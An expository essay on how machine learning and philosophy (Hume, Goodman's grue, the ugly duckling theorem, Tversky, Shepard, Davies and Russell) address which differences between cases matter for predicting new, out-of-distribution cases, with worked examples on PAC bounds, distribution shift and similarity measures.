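# Which differences between cases matter: relevance, similarity and out-of-distribution prediction in machine learning

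## Learning from examples and predicting new cases

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples with known answers and applies it to cases whose answers it has not been given. A bank, for example, fits a model to past loans and runs it on new applicants, and a hospital does the same with old and new scans. Every new case differs from the old ones in some way. The applicant has a different birthday, or the scanner has had a software update. Most such differences should not affect the prediction, but a few should. How a program could tell which ones should is a central problem in the theory of machine learning and in some much older philosophy.

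### Inputs, outputs and candidate rules

An *input*, written x, is the description of one case, such as a photo or a patient's record. Its *features* are measurable properties, such as the value of a pixel, a person's age or a word in a prompt. The *output* or *label*, y, is the answer, for instance "cat" or "will repay". The *target function* f is the true rule from inputs to correct outputs, so that y = f(x). Because f is unknown, the learner (the algorithm that does the fitting) works from a set of m training cases, each an input with its correct output. It searches a *hypothesis class* H, a set of candidate rules, and returns one of them, h. In a neural network, each setting of the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) gives one hypothesis.

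A single true rule f is an idealisation, because two patients with identical records may have different illnesses. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore starts from P(y|x), the probability of each output given the input, and treats f as the special case in which one output has all the probability. The single rule is an adequate simplification as long as the distributions do not change.

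The *training error* of h is the fraction of training cases that h gets wrong, and anyone can count it. People care about something else, the probability that h errs on a fresh case, and a probability makes no sense until somebody says where fresh cases come from. Learning theorists answer with an assumption. There is one distribution D, unknown to the learner, and every training case and every later case is an independent draw from it. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) gives the standard statement under the usual abbreviation, i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", for reasons that the next few paragraphs make plain.)

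Practitioners rely on the same assumption when they test. Spelda and Stritecky's *Human Induction in Machine Learning* describes the one experimental routine the field depends on, which is to split the available data in two, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Because both parts come from the same source, the score on the held-out part estimates the error under D and gives no information about the error under any other distribution.

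### What the shared distribution buys

Suppose that H is finite, that it contains f, and that the learner returns a hypothesis with no training error. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, proves that it is then enough to have

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

training cases. With that many, the error of h on new cases is at most ε, except with probability δ. So ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky training set: the hypothesis is *probably* (1 − δ) *approximately* (ε) correct.

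In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis is right on one random training case with probability at most 1 − ε, and on all m independent cases with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them is right on every training case is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

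The textbook works through an example with 30 yes-or-no features. The candidate rules are conjunctions, such as "feature 3 and feature 12 but not feature 7". Each feature can appear plain, appear negated or be left out, which gives 3^30 rules, plus one that always answers no, or about 206 trillion in total. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, the formula gives 20 × (30 ln 3 + ln 100), or about 752 training cases. There are over a billion possible inputs, so fewer than one in a million of them are enough. The number is this small largely because the rules are restricted to conjunctions. If H contains every yes-or-no function of the 30 features, the formula gives about 14.9 billion cases, which is more than the number of distinct inputs.

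Neural networks have infinitely many hypotheses, or close to it, so the VC-dimension replaces ln |H| as the measure of size. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that modern networks are typically so large relative to their training sets that the standard theorems cannot explain their success, even when the training and test distributions are the same. A second gap in the theory concerns the distribution itself.

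The proof uses the same distribution D to define a bad hypothesis and to supply the training cases, so each draw has a probability of at least ε of exposing a bad hypothesis. This reasoning fails if the new cases come from another distribution D′. A hypothesis can have high error under D′ but no error under D, in which case it is certain to fit every training case and increasing m will not rule it out. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) stress that the sufficient sample size is the same for every distribution. They also require D to stay fixed through both training and testing, so the guarantee does not cover a change from D to D′.

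### The red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues give a toy case. Someone trains a neural network to distinguish photos of cats from photos of dogs until it does extremely well, but by accident the top-left pixel of every training photo is red. The network is then given a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. It might have learned the plain rule, "cat or dog", or the reversing rule, "cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red".

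| Animal | Top-left pixel | Plain rule | Reversing rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | cat | cat | yes |
| dog | red | dog | dog | yes |
| cat | yellow | cat | dog | no |
| dog | yellow | dog | cat | no |

In symbols, let a be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let p be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The plain rule is a, and the reversing rule is a ⊕ p, where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Both rules have zero error under the training distribution D. If a fraction q of the new photos have a yellow pixel, the reversing rule has error q on them. Another million photos with red pixels would not help distinguish the rules, because both classify such photos correctly. The bound still holds, since it applies only to error under D.

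The reversing rule seems perverse, and Aaronson and colleagues agree that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail by learning it. But the classical theorems don't explain why a system would succeed. The reversing rule's complexity doesn't explain it either, since a network can represent that rule nearly as easily as the plain one. The case is a modern relative of Nelson Goodman's "grue" riddle. Even if the training distribution, test distribution, sample and hypothesis class are all fixed, the outcome depends on which hypotheses the learning algorithm favours by default. Their theorem about rules that depend on few features is one attempt to identify which defaults would work.

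### Three things that go by the name of relevance

The pixel is plainly irrelevant in one sense, but "irrelevant" can describe at least three different relations, and switching between them causes much confusion.

From here on, "relevant feature" means only a feature that the target depends on. Two inputs that differ only in such a feature can have different correct outputs.

*The feature predicts the output in the training data.* The two are statistically associated in the training distribution, so knowing the feature's value changes the odds of the output there.

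*The trained model uses the feature.* Changing this feature alone can change the model's output. This is a property of h, whether or not f depends on the feature.

The red pixel example shows that they can differ. If the network has learned the reversing rule, it uses the pixel even though the correct answer does not depend on it. The pixel also doesn't predict anything in the training data, because a feature that never varies cannot separate cats from dogs. Anyone searching the training set for suspicious correlations would therefore miss it.

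If every cat photo has a red pixel and every dog photo a yellow one, the pixel's color predicts the label perfectly even though the target does not depend on it. This makes the color a *spurious feature*. A network might learn a *shortcut*, a rule based on the pixel that classifies these photos perfectly but is useless on the next batch. It might instead use the ears and ignore the pixel. Its training error would be zero either way. Backgrounds play the same role in more realistic collections. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives the example of cats that all sit in cages or at home and dogs that all stand on grass or snow.

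*Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a costly mistake by a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have distinguished the patients' blood from the students' with near-perfect accuracy using differences in age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, but none of these would separate the sick from the healthy among the people the test was meant for.

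The target can also depend on a feature that doesn't help predict the label on its own. Suppose the photo archive had always used a yellow corner pixel to mean "reverse the label". Then the reversing rule would be the target function and the pixel would be relevant, but the training set of red-cornered photos would be exactly the same. Even with both colours in the training set, examining one feature at a time can miss this dependence. If there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, and red and yellow pixels are spread evenly among both, half the photos with each pixel colour are labelled "cat" and half "dog", so predicting the label requires both the pixel colour and the animal.

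The three relations also call for different checks. We can check whether a feature predicts the output by counting how often the two occur together, and whether the model uses the feature by editing the photo and running the model again. To check whether the target depends on the feature, we need the correct answer for an altered case. That case may be of a kind that never occurred in training, and the training data alone may not contain the answer.

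The toy case simplifies by treating "cat or dog" as a single feature. A real network receives only pixels, and changing one pixel almost never turns a cat into a dog. If each pixel counted as a feature, almost nothing in a photo would be relevant. The definition is useful only once somebody has described the cases in features that are worth changing one at a time, and choosing that description is a substantial step.

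### Kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. The joint probability of inputs and outputs can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the input distribution P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. The night images differ in contrast and brightness, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

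In *label shift*, the proportions of the outputs, P(y), change while P(x|y) stays the same. A lecture from the University of Pennsylvania gives the example of a flu outbreak, in which more people have flu but flu produces the same symptoms as before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without it do. When 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 30% chance of having it. When 30% of patients have flu, the chance is about 77%. The best prediction for a patient with a fever therefore changes from "no flu" to "flu", but a classifier fitted before the outbreak would still predict "no flu".

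In *concept shift*, the relationship between input and output, P(y|x), changes, while the distribution of inputs may stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so the correct label for the same picture of a drink depends on the region. Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a supervised model estimates.

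These categories can overlap. In the flu example, P(y|x) also changed, although nothing about the disease had changed, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the difference between covariate shift and label shift as subtle. Dive into Deep Learning suggests that covariate shift is the natural assumption where the input causes the output, and label shift where the output causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Real shifts may combine the two. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that neither assumption alone is sufficient for common tasks, and analyses a kind of shift that contains both. The category can also depend on which features count as the input. When the dogs move indoors, P(y | whole photo) stays the same, so the shift is a covariate shift, but for a model that uses only the background, P(y | background) changes and the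 same move is a concept shift.

The yellow pixel is a covariate shift, supposedly the benign kind of shift, in which the correct rule stays the same. The standard remedy is to weight each training case by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. This requires every kind of new case to have had some chance of occurring in training. Photos with yellow pixels had none, so their weight would be infinite, and there is no training photo to apply it to.

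If the training and test distributions can differ in any way, no method can reliably predict new cases. Dive into Deep Learning imagines that from tomorrow all cats are dogs and all dogs are cats, but the photos don't change. A classifier that sees only the new photos could not distinguish that world from one in which everything stayed the same.

David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century when he asked what grounds anyone has for expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, since no number of past cases logically implies anything about new ones. Assuming that past and new cases come from a single distribution does not solve this problem. As Spelda and Stritecky argue, the expectation that new data will resemble the old is itself an inference from past to future, so a theory that assumes it cannot justify it without circular reasoning.

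## Why similarity alone cannot say which cases are alike

The obvious way to make a prediction about a new case is to look for old cases that resemble it. A doctor thinks of earlier patients like the one in front of her, and a bank compares an applicant with past borrowers. This reasoning has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Similar cases have similar outcomes.
2. This case is similar to those past cases.
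3. So this case will turn out as they did.

The argument works only if "similar" means the same thing in both premises. If two cases are similar when they agree on every feature that the target function depends on, the first premise is true by definition, but nobody can check the second without already knowing which features those are. If sharing any one feature is enough, the second premise is true of almost any pair, but the first is false, because a cat photo and a dog photo can have the same red corner pixel and need different labels.

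A defender of the argument will want something in between, an overall resemblance that people can recognise before they know what matters.

### Goodman's objections

Nelson Goodman attacked that idea in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). He argues that if two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. He also argues that counting shared properties can't show that a and b are more alike than c and d, because any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two.

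Naming the respect in which two things are similar completes the claim, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant. Goodman compares similarity with motion. "The train is moving" is incomplete until someone names a frame of reference, and then it is a good statement. "These two things are similar" is also incomplete, but adding "in being red" makes it mean only that both things are red.

Goodman's objection about prediction applies most directly to learning from examples. He guarantees that the future will resemble the past, but he can't say in what way. Suppose that on a graph of pressure against volume, all the points so far lie on a straight line. A next point on the line would resemble the earlier ones in lying on that line with them, but a point far above it would also resemble them, in lying on a certain curve that passes through them all. There is such a curve for every possible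 next value, so any result would continue the series in some respect. Goodman suspects that people's standards of similarity depend on how they make inductions, rather than the other way round, and his "grue" riddle is about which regularities they may extend to new cases.

Which respects count also depends on who is comparing the cases. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. Goodman also describes three glasses, the first two filled with colourless liquid and the third with bright red liquid. The first two look alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

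### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe derived an exact form of Goodman's claim about counting properties. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

If we treat a property as the class of things that have it, then n objects give 2^n properties, because each object can be in or out of a class. A class that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such classes. Every pair of distinct objects therefore shares exactly 2^(n−2) properties.

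Take two swans, s and t, and a duckling, d. The eight classes are the empty one, {s}, {t}, {d}, {s, t}, {s, d}, {t, d} and {s, t, d}.

| Pair | Classes containing both |
|---|---|
| the two swans | {s, t} and {s, t, d} |
| first swan and duckling | {s, d} and {s, t, d} |
| second swan and duckling | {t, d} and {s, t, d} |

Each pair shares two classes, which is 2^(3−2). Goodman gives the same count, but he leaves out the empty class, so his total is 2^n − 1 classes.

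Excluding {s, d} because it is just a list, not a real property, does not avoid the problem if every logical combination of respectable features also counts as a feature. The cat and dog photos have two features, the animal and the colour of the corner pixel, so there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules on them, including the reversing rule. A red-cornered cat differs from a yellow-cornered cat in one of the original features and from a yellow-cornered dog in both, yet for each pair, exactly 8 of the 16 rules give the two photos different answers. This is because we can choose a feature on which the two photos differ and pair each rule g with the rule "g, reversed if this feature is present". The reversal changes the answer for only one of the photos, so exactly one rule in each pair separates them. Half the rules therefore separate any two photos that differ in at least one feature.

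The theorem assumes that all classes count equally. Suppose instead that each class C has a weight w(C), and that the similarity of two objects is the total weight of the classes that contain both. If the weight depends only on the size of the class, for example if small classes count more than large ones, all pairs are still equally similar, because every pair belongs to the same number of classes of each size. To make some pairs more similar than others, the weights must differ between classes of the same size, such as {s, t} and {s, d}, and counting classes gives no reason to weight one more than the other.

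People rightly give "swan" more weight than an arbitrary list, so for practical purposes two swans are still more alike than a swan and a duckling. The theorem shows that this judgement depends on the weighting, which must come from something other than the number of shared properties. Goodman considers weighting properties by importance and objects that importance varies too much with context and interests to support a fixed notion of similarity. That is a good objection to a single, all-purpose similarity, but it leaves open whether there are right weights for one particular prediction.

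### Nearest neighbours and the choice of units

The *nearest-neighbour* method is a simple learning algorithm that puts the natural argument into practice. It stores the training cases and gives each new case the output of the closest one. "Closest" usually means the smallest straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature.

Suppose the new person is 50 years old and 1.80 m tall, and there are two stored cases.

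| Stored case | Age | Height | Distance in years and metres | Distance in years and centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 1.60 m | 1.02 | 20.02 |
| B | 55 | 1.79 m | 5.00 | 5.10 |

With height in metres, A is nearer and the new person gets A's output. Changing the unit to centimetres makes B nearer, because a given difference in height then counts a hundred times as much relative to a difference in age. The switch happens when a one-centimetre difference in height counts as much as a difference of about a quarter of a year in age.

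Practitioners often rescale each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread in the training data, so that the unit no longer matters. The sample then determines how many years of age count as much as a centimetre of height. If ages in the sample have a standard deviation of 20 years and heights one of 10 cm, B is nearer. If the people in the sample are almost the same age, with a standard deviation of one year, A is nearer. How widely a feature varies in a sample need not be related to whether the outcome depends on it.

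No single scale is right for every question. B is the better guide to the new person's trouser length, and A is the better guide to the year she left school. A bank or hospital that used one distance for all its predictions would get a poor match for one of these questions.

The same difficulty arises in unsupervised learning, where a program groups cases without labels. Lauc (2020), in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction*, argues that philosophical discussion of similarity can make practitioners aware of the limits of such methods. In supervised learning, practitioners can at least try several scales and keep the one that predicts best on held-out cases, but this comparison requires labels.

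### Quine's innate sense of similarity

People and animals begin to generalise before anyone tells them which features to weigh. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) begins by asking what tends to confirm an induction, and connects this question with "an innate flair" for natural kinds, the groupings that people find natural. One of his puzzles comes from Carl Hempel. A black raven seems to confirm that all ravens are black. A green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, should likewise confirm that all non-black things are non-ravens, a logically equivalent claim. Almost nobody thinks that looking at leaves is a way to study ravens, and Quine tries to explain why by asking which groupings count as kinds.

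Quine argues that some standard of similarity must come before learning. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, once rewarded for responding to a red circle, will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such prior spacing of qualities, Quine says, all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different, and no animal could form a habit. In that situation, which is the one the ugly duckling theorem describes, an animal would have no reason to extend its response to one new stimulus rather than another.

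In a passage that the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine says that our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for reasonable success in primitive inductions. It changes as a person matures, and scientific theory eventually provides standards of similarity that can differ greatly from first impressions. For example, a whale looks like a large fish, but a zoologist who wants to predict its body temperature will group it with cattle.

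This explanation of where the weights come from is plausible but limited. Selection could favour weights that worked for the ancestors of people and pigeons, on matters that affected their survival. It could not have adjusted anyone's sense of similarity to hormone levels in a blood sample or to the output of two scanners. The explanation also relies on evolutionary biology, which is a product of induction, so it cannot answer Hume's question about why past success should continue. It does explain how a creature could start life with a useful bias without reasoning its way to it. A newly built program has no such ancestry and gets its initial standard of similarity from its designers, although training can alter that standard in a neural network.

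### Tversky's weighted features

Goodman complained that similarity varies with context, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated the variation as something to measure. Psychologists had mostly represented objects as points in a space and dissimilarity as the distance between them. Distance is symmetric, but people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so if Jamaica is close to Cuba and Cuba is close to Russia, Jamaica can't be very far from Russia. Yet Jamaica resembles Cuba in location and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, while Jamaica and Russia did not seem alike at all.

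In Tversky's *contrast model*, each object is a set of features, A for object a and B for object b, and

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

The first term measures the features that a and b share, the second measures those that only a has, and the third measures those that only b has. The function f gives each set of features a weight, or salience, and θ, α and β set how much each term counts. If α and β are unequal, the similarity of a to b can differ from that of b to a.

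For example, block letters can be compared using their strokes as features. E has four strokes, F has three of those, and I has only the upright. If every stroke has weight 1 and θ = α = β = 1, E and F score 3 − 1 = 2, while F and I score 1 − 2 = −1, so F is more like E. If the weight of E's bottom stroke is raised to 5, the score for E and F drops to 3 − 5 = −2, while the score for F and I stays at −1, so F is more like I.

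Tversky tested the model on 12 vehicles. One group of 48 people rated the similarity of every pair, and another group of 40 listed the vehicles' features. The number of shared features correlated with the ratings at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Counting distinctive features as well raised the correlation to 0.72, and weighting features by how often people had mentioned them raised it to 0.87. It reached 0.94 when Tversky derived the weights from the similarity ratings themselves, which describes the ratings well but provides no independent source for the weights.

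Other experiments changed the weights people gave to features without changing the objects being compared. When one group was asked whether Sweden, Hungary or Poland was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% of another group chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argues that people give more weight to features that usefully divide the options. The question also matters. Most people asked which pair was more similar chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, but most of those asked which pair was more different also chose the two Germanys.

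So similarity can depend on context and still be a precise quantity, which answers part of Goodman's complaint. But this does not support the original argument from similar cases to similar outcomes. Tversky presents the model as a description of how people judge similarity, and he assumes that they have already extracted a short list of relevant features from everything they know about an object. *On the similarity of features* objects that people identify the features themselves by judging similarity, so features cannot be defined in advance or apart from a context. Even with an agreed list, nothing in the Austrian experiment suggests that the country people find most similar to Austria would be the best guide to its unemployment rate.

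### Distances in psychological space

Roger Shepard extended the geometric approach in 1987 by proposing a universal law of generalisation. If an animal has learned that one stimulus has some consequence, the probability that it responds in the same way to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance d between them, as e^(−kd). Here d is distance in a psychological space rather than a physical difference, such as one in wavelength. Researchers construct this space by placing stimuli close together when subjects readily confuse them or treat them alike.

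Shepard also explained why the curve should have this shape. Suppose a bird finds one berry edible. Edible berries occupy some region of the space, but the bird does not know where the region ends. In one dimension, suppose the region is an interval of length L, equally likely to be in any position that contains the first berry. A second berry at distance d is then inside the interval with probability 1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L. The bird does not know L either, but averaging over its possible values gives a curve close to an exponential under a wide range of assumptions about how likely each value is.

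Shepard's law is an empirical claim, since logic doesn't require one simple curve to fit the responses to colours, shapes and sounds. But the psychological space is built from the subjects' own generalisations, so it shows only what they treat as alike. Whether they are right to treat edible berries as alike, for example, depends on whether those berries form a compact region in the space. Shepard thought that evolution had arranged this, and *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (Russell, 1986) describes a main theme of Shepard's work as the way our neurological development reflects the world's regularities. That is a reasonable hypothesis for berries, but it gives no reason to expect loan defaults to form a compact region in anyone's psychological space.

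In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors proposes that people have separate spaces for colour, sound, taste and shape instead of a single space. Context determines which spaces matter and how far to stretch each axis. His main addition is the requirement that a natural property correspond to a *convex* region, one that contains everything between any two of its members. For example, if two shades are red, so are the shades between them. He draws the boundaries by giving each category a prototype, or most typical example, and assigning every point to the nearest prototype, which always produces convex regions.

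Convexity removes most of the arbitrary classes that make the ugly duckling theorem work. On the axis of age, "from 50 to 55" is convex, while "50 or 55 but nothing between" is not. But which classes are convex depends on how the points are ordered. Goodman asked whether middle C is more like the D next to it or the C an octave higher. If the notes are ordered by frequency, any convex region that contains both Cs also contains D. If they are arranged by note name, the two Cs are neighbours. Both arrangements are useful to musicians, for different purposes. Gärdenfors's account makes the choice of space explicit, but someone who wants to predict a new outcome still needs to know which space puts cases with similar outcomes close together.

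### Knowing what determines what

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Todd Davies and Stuart Russell asked what a reasoner must know to draw a sound conclusion from one similar case. They begin with two cars, Bob's and John's, both 1982 Mustangs of the same type. If John's is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's is red, that's no reason to think Bob's is. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity cannot explain why only the first inference is good.

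A general rule, such as "all Mustangs of this type are worth $3,500", would justify the first inference, but it would also make John's car unnecessary. Davies and Russell want background knowledge that is strong enough to guarantee the conclusion and too weak to yield it without the example. Their solution is a *determination*. F determines G if any two cases with the same value of F have the same value of G:

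for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

Type, year and condition determine a car's value, and someone can know this without knowing the value of any car. Once they learn what one car is worth, they can infer the value of another that matches it in all three. They can't infer the second car's colour from the first's in the same way, because type and year don't determine colour.

Their program uses a determination to find the native language of a man called Jack.

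| Person | Nationality | Sex | Height | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | UK | male | 6′ | ? |
| Giuseppe | Italy | male | 6′ | Italian |
| Jill | UK | female | 5′10″ | English |

Giuseppe shares more features with Jack than Jill does, so a nearest-neighbour program that weighted the three features equally would predict "Italian". Davies and Russell give their program the rule that nationality determines native language, with an exception for the Swiss. The program looks for someone of Jack's nationality, finds Jill and returns "English" without checking sex or height.

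A determination is a claim that the target function depends only on the features in a certain list. A longer list is always safer, and if a single true rule exists, a complete description of each case trivially determines the outcome. But no two cases share a complete description, so a rule that required one would never apply to a new case. Shorter lists make a determination more useful because more cases can match on them.

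Switzerland is not the only exception, and real determinations often have some. Many British citizens, for example, grew up speaking Welsh or Punjabi. When a determination has exceptions, one example no longer guarantees the conclusion. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) therefore adds a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity, and uses both to define relevance logically and probabilistically.

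People also have to learn determinations, and they do so from other cases. Russell describes a traveller who meets her first Italian. She hears him speak Italian and concludes that Italians speak Italian, but when she learns that he is called Giuseppe, she doesn't conclude that all Italians are. Her only direct evidence for either generalisation is this one man. She treats the two differently because she knows that people in other countries mostly share a language but have many different names. Russell requires such higher-level regularities to have this external support, from instances that are not instances of the rule in question.

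Russell also allows for weaker knowledge. Jewel type does not determine colour, because diamonds come in several colours. But sapphires, rubies and amethysts support the rule that if many stones of one type have all had the same colour, the rest will too. With that rule, we can infer that other emeralds are green after seeing many green ones, but not after seeing only one. More general regularities can support such a rule in turn, but he accepts that the chain eventually ends in plain generalisation from instances, with no further justification.

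Other photo collections could support the rule that the animal alone determines the label of a cat or dog photo, if the corner pixels in those collections vary and the labels do not vary with them.

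## Goodman's riddle and which regularities may be projected

We can use other photo collections as a guide only if we already know that they are the right ones to compare with. Goodman made the same point about metals in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us a reason to think that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son gives us no reason to think that the other men there are. Both inferences go from an instance to a generalisation, so their logical form can't explain why only the first is good.

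Russell's traveller suggests as an explanation that experience with other materials has shown that pieces of one material usually conduct alike. Goodman considers this explanation and finds that the same problem arises for the rule about materials. The uniformity of iron is an instance of the rule "things of the same material conduct alike", but also of the rule "things that are all of one material, or all on one desk, conduct alike". Nobody would use the second rule to infer from iron that the objects on a desk conduct alike. But to reject that rule, we must already be able to tell which generalisations gain support from their instances. Goodman calls such generalisations lawlike, or *projectible*.

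### Green and grue

Suppose all the emeralds examined before a certain time T are green. Goodman introduces a predicate, *grue*, which applies to things examined before T if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.

Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. Each one is an instance of "all emeralds are green" and of "all emeralds are grue", so on a definition of confirmation that looks only at instances, the two hypotheses have equal support. They disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before T, since the first hypothesis implies that it is green and the second that it is blue. No stone has to change colour. (Aaronson and colleagues use the popular version, "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter", in which stones do change, but the argument is the same.)

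The problem extends beyond emeralds. Goodman defines an "emerose" as an emerald examined before T or a rose examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, which supports the prediction that roses examined later will be blue. With a suitable choice of predicates, the same observations of green emeralds support any prediction.

Goodman argues that a theory of induction that gives absurd results can't be defended by pointing out that people avoid such predicates in practice. He regards these predicates as especially clear cases of a widespread problem. The defense is even weaker for machine learning, because a large network's hypothesis class contains countless functions that no person would think of using.

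This problem differs from Hume's, because even with a full answer to Hume we would still have to choose between green and grue. Hume asked what connects predictions with past experience, and answered that observed regularities create habits of expectation. Goodman thinks this answer is reasonable but imprecise, because only some regularities create such habits. For example, every word his audience had heard came before the final sentence of his lecture, but that gave them no reason to expect that every word still to come would also precede that sentence.

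Goodman thinks we justify rules of deduction and the inferences we accept by adjusting each to fit the other. He wants to justify induction the same way. A solution would then be a general rule that separates the predictions we accept as valid from the ones we reject, and it would not have to guarantee that the accepted predictions come true.

### The reply from simplicity

Whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on which predicates we start with. Goodman uses this point to answer Rudolf Carnap's proposal to project only "purely qualitative" predicates, which make no reference to particular times or places. The proposal is closely related to most people's first reaction to "grue", which is that it is needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Let *bleen* apply to things examined before T if they are blue and to other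 things if they are green. We need a date to define "grue" and "bleen" in terms of "green" and "blue", but we also need one to define "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", since "green" applies to things examined before T if they are grue and to other things if they are bleen.

Aaronson and colleagues give a small model that makes the question exact. They describe each stone by two features, the time t and its "emeraldness" e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. The two hypotheses are

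green: f(t, e) = e

grue: f(t, e) = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise.

The green hypothesis depends on one feature and the grue hypothesis on two, so a learner that prefers sparse hypotheses (those that depend on few features) will choose green. But someone could record the same stones with another feature in place of e:

g = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise.

| Stone | Time | e | g | Output of "green" | Output of "grue" |
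|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emerald | before T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sapphire | before T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| emerald | T or later | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sapphire | T or later | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The "grue" column is identical to the g column, so in the features (t, g) the grue hypothesis is g and uses one feature. The green hypothesis is now g before T and 1 − g afterwards, so it needs two. The order of preference has reversed, although the stones and the predictions haven't changed. The new description loses no information, because t and g determine e.

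Simplicity in this sense therefore depends on which features are basic. Aaronson and colleagues accept this and assume that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as the channels of sight and hearing. Their theorem about sparse hypotheses depends on that assumption. Almost anyone would agree that e is a more sensible feature than g, but counting features can't explain why.

### Entrenchment

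Goodman's solution is to compare how often people have used each predicate in past predictions. They have used "green" in many and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman says we should project the one whose predicates are better entrenched.

This breaks the tie, and it suits Goodman's aim of describing accepted practice. But it seems to make good reasoning depend on historical accident. Hatef (2024) points out in *Projectibility and Science* that an induction is then proper only relative to a language, which casts doubt on the reliability of inductive knowledge. Under the same rule, a community that had always projected "grue" should expect blue emeralds.

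Goodman could reply that languages aren't arbitrary. Hatef himself notes that they developed under pressure from the world, so predicates that badly misled people would tend to disappear. That is a reason to trust old predicates in general, but not to prefer "green" to "grue", because until T the people who project "grue" make the same successful predictions about emeralds as everyone else.

New words are also a difficulty because they have no record of past use. Goodman allows a new word to inherit some entrenchment from related predicates already in use, which works better for a newly discovered metal than for an idea with no closely related predicates. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, objects that entrenchment would favour an old theory with many ad hoc corrections over a simple and accurate new one. He also asks how to measure entrenchment,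 since it is unclear whether an experiment that someone can repeat at home a thousand times a day should count for more or less than one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare.

### Natural properties

Quine's answer to the riddle rests on people's innate sense of similarity. A realist says instead that "green" is better than "grue" because of how the world is, regardless of anyone's language or sense of similarity. David Lewis held that only a small minority of properties match the real divisions in nature, and he expected physics to discover them.

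Richard Swinburne defended the related idea of giving priority to qualitative predicates, which we can apply to a thing without knowing its relation to a particular time, place or object. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that this distinction does not correctly separate the predicates we may project from those we may not. "Born in France" refers to a particular place, yet a random sample is a good way to estimate how many members of a group were born there.

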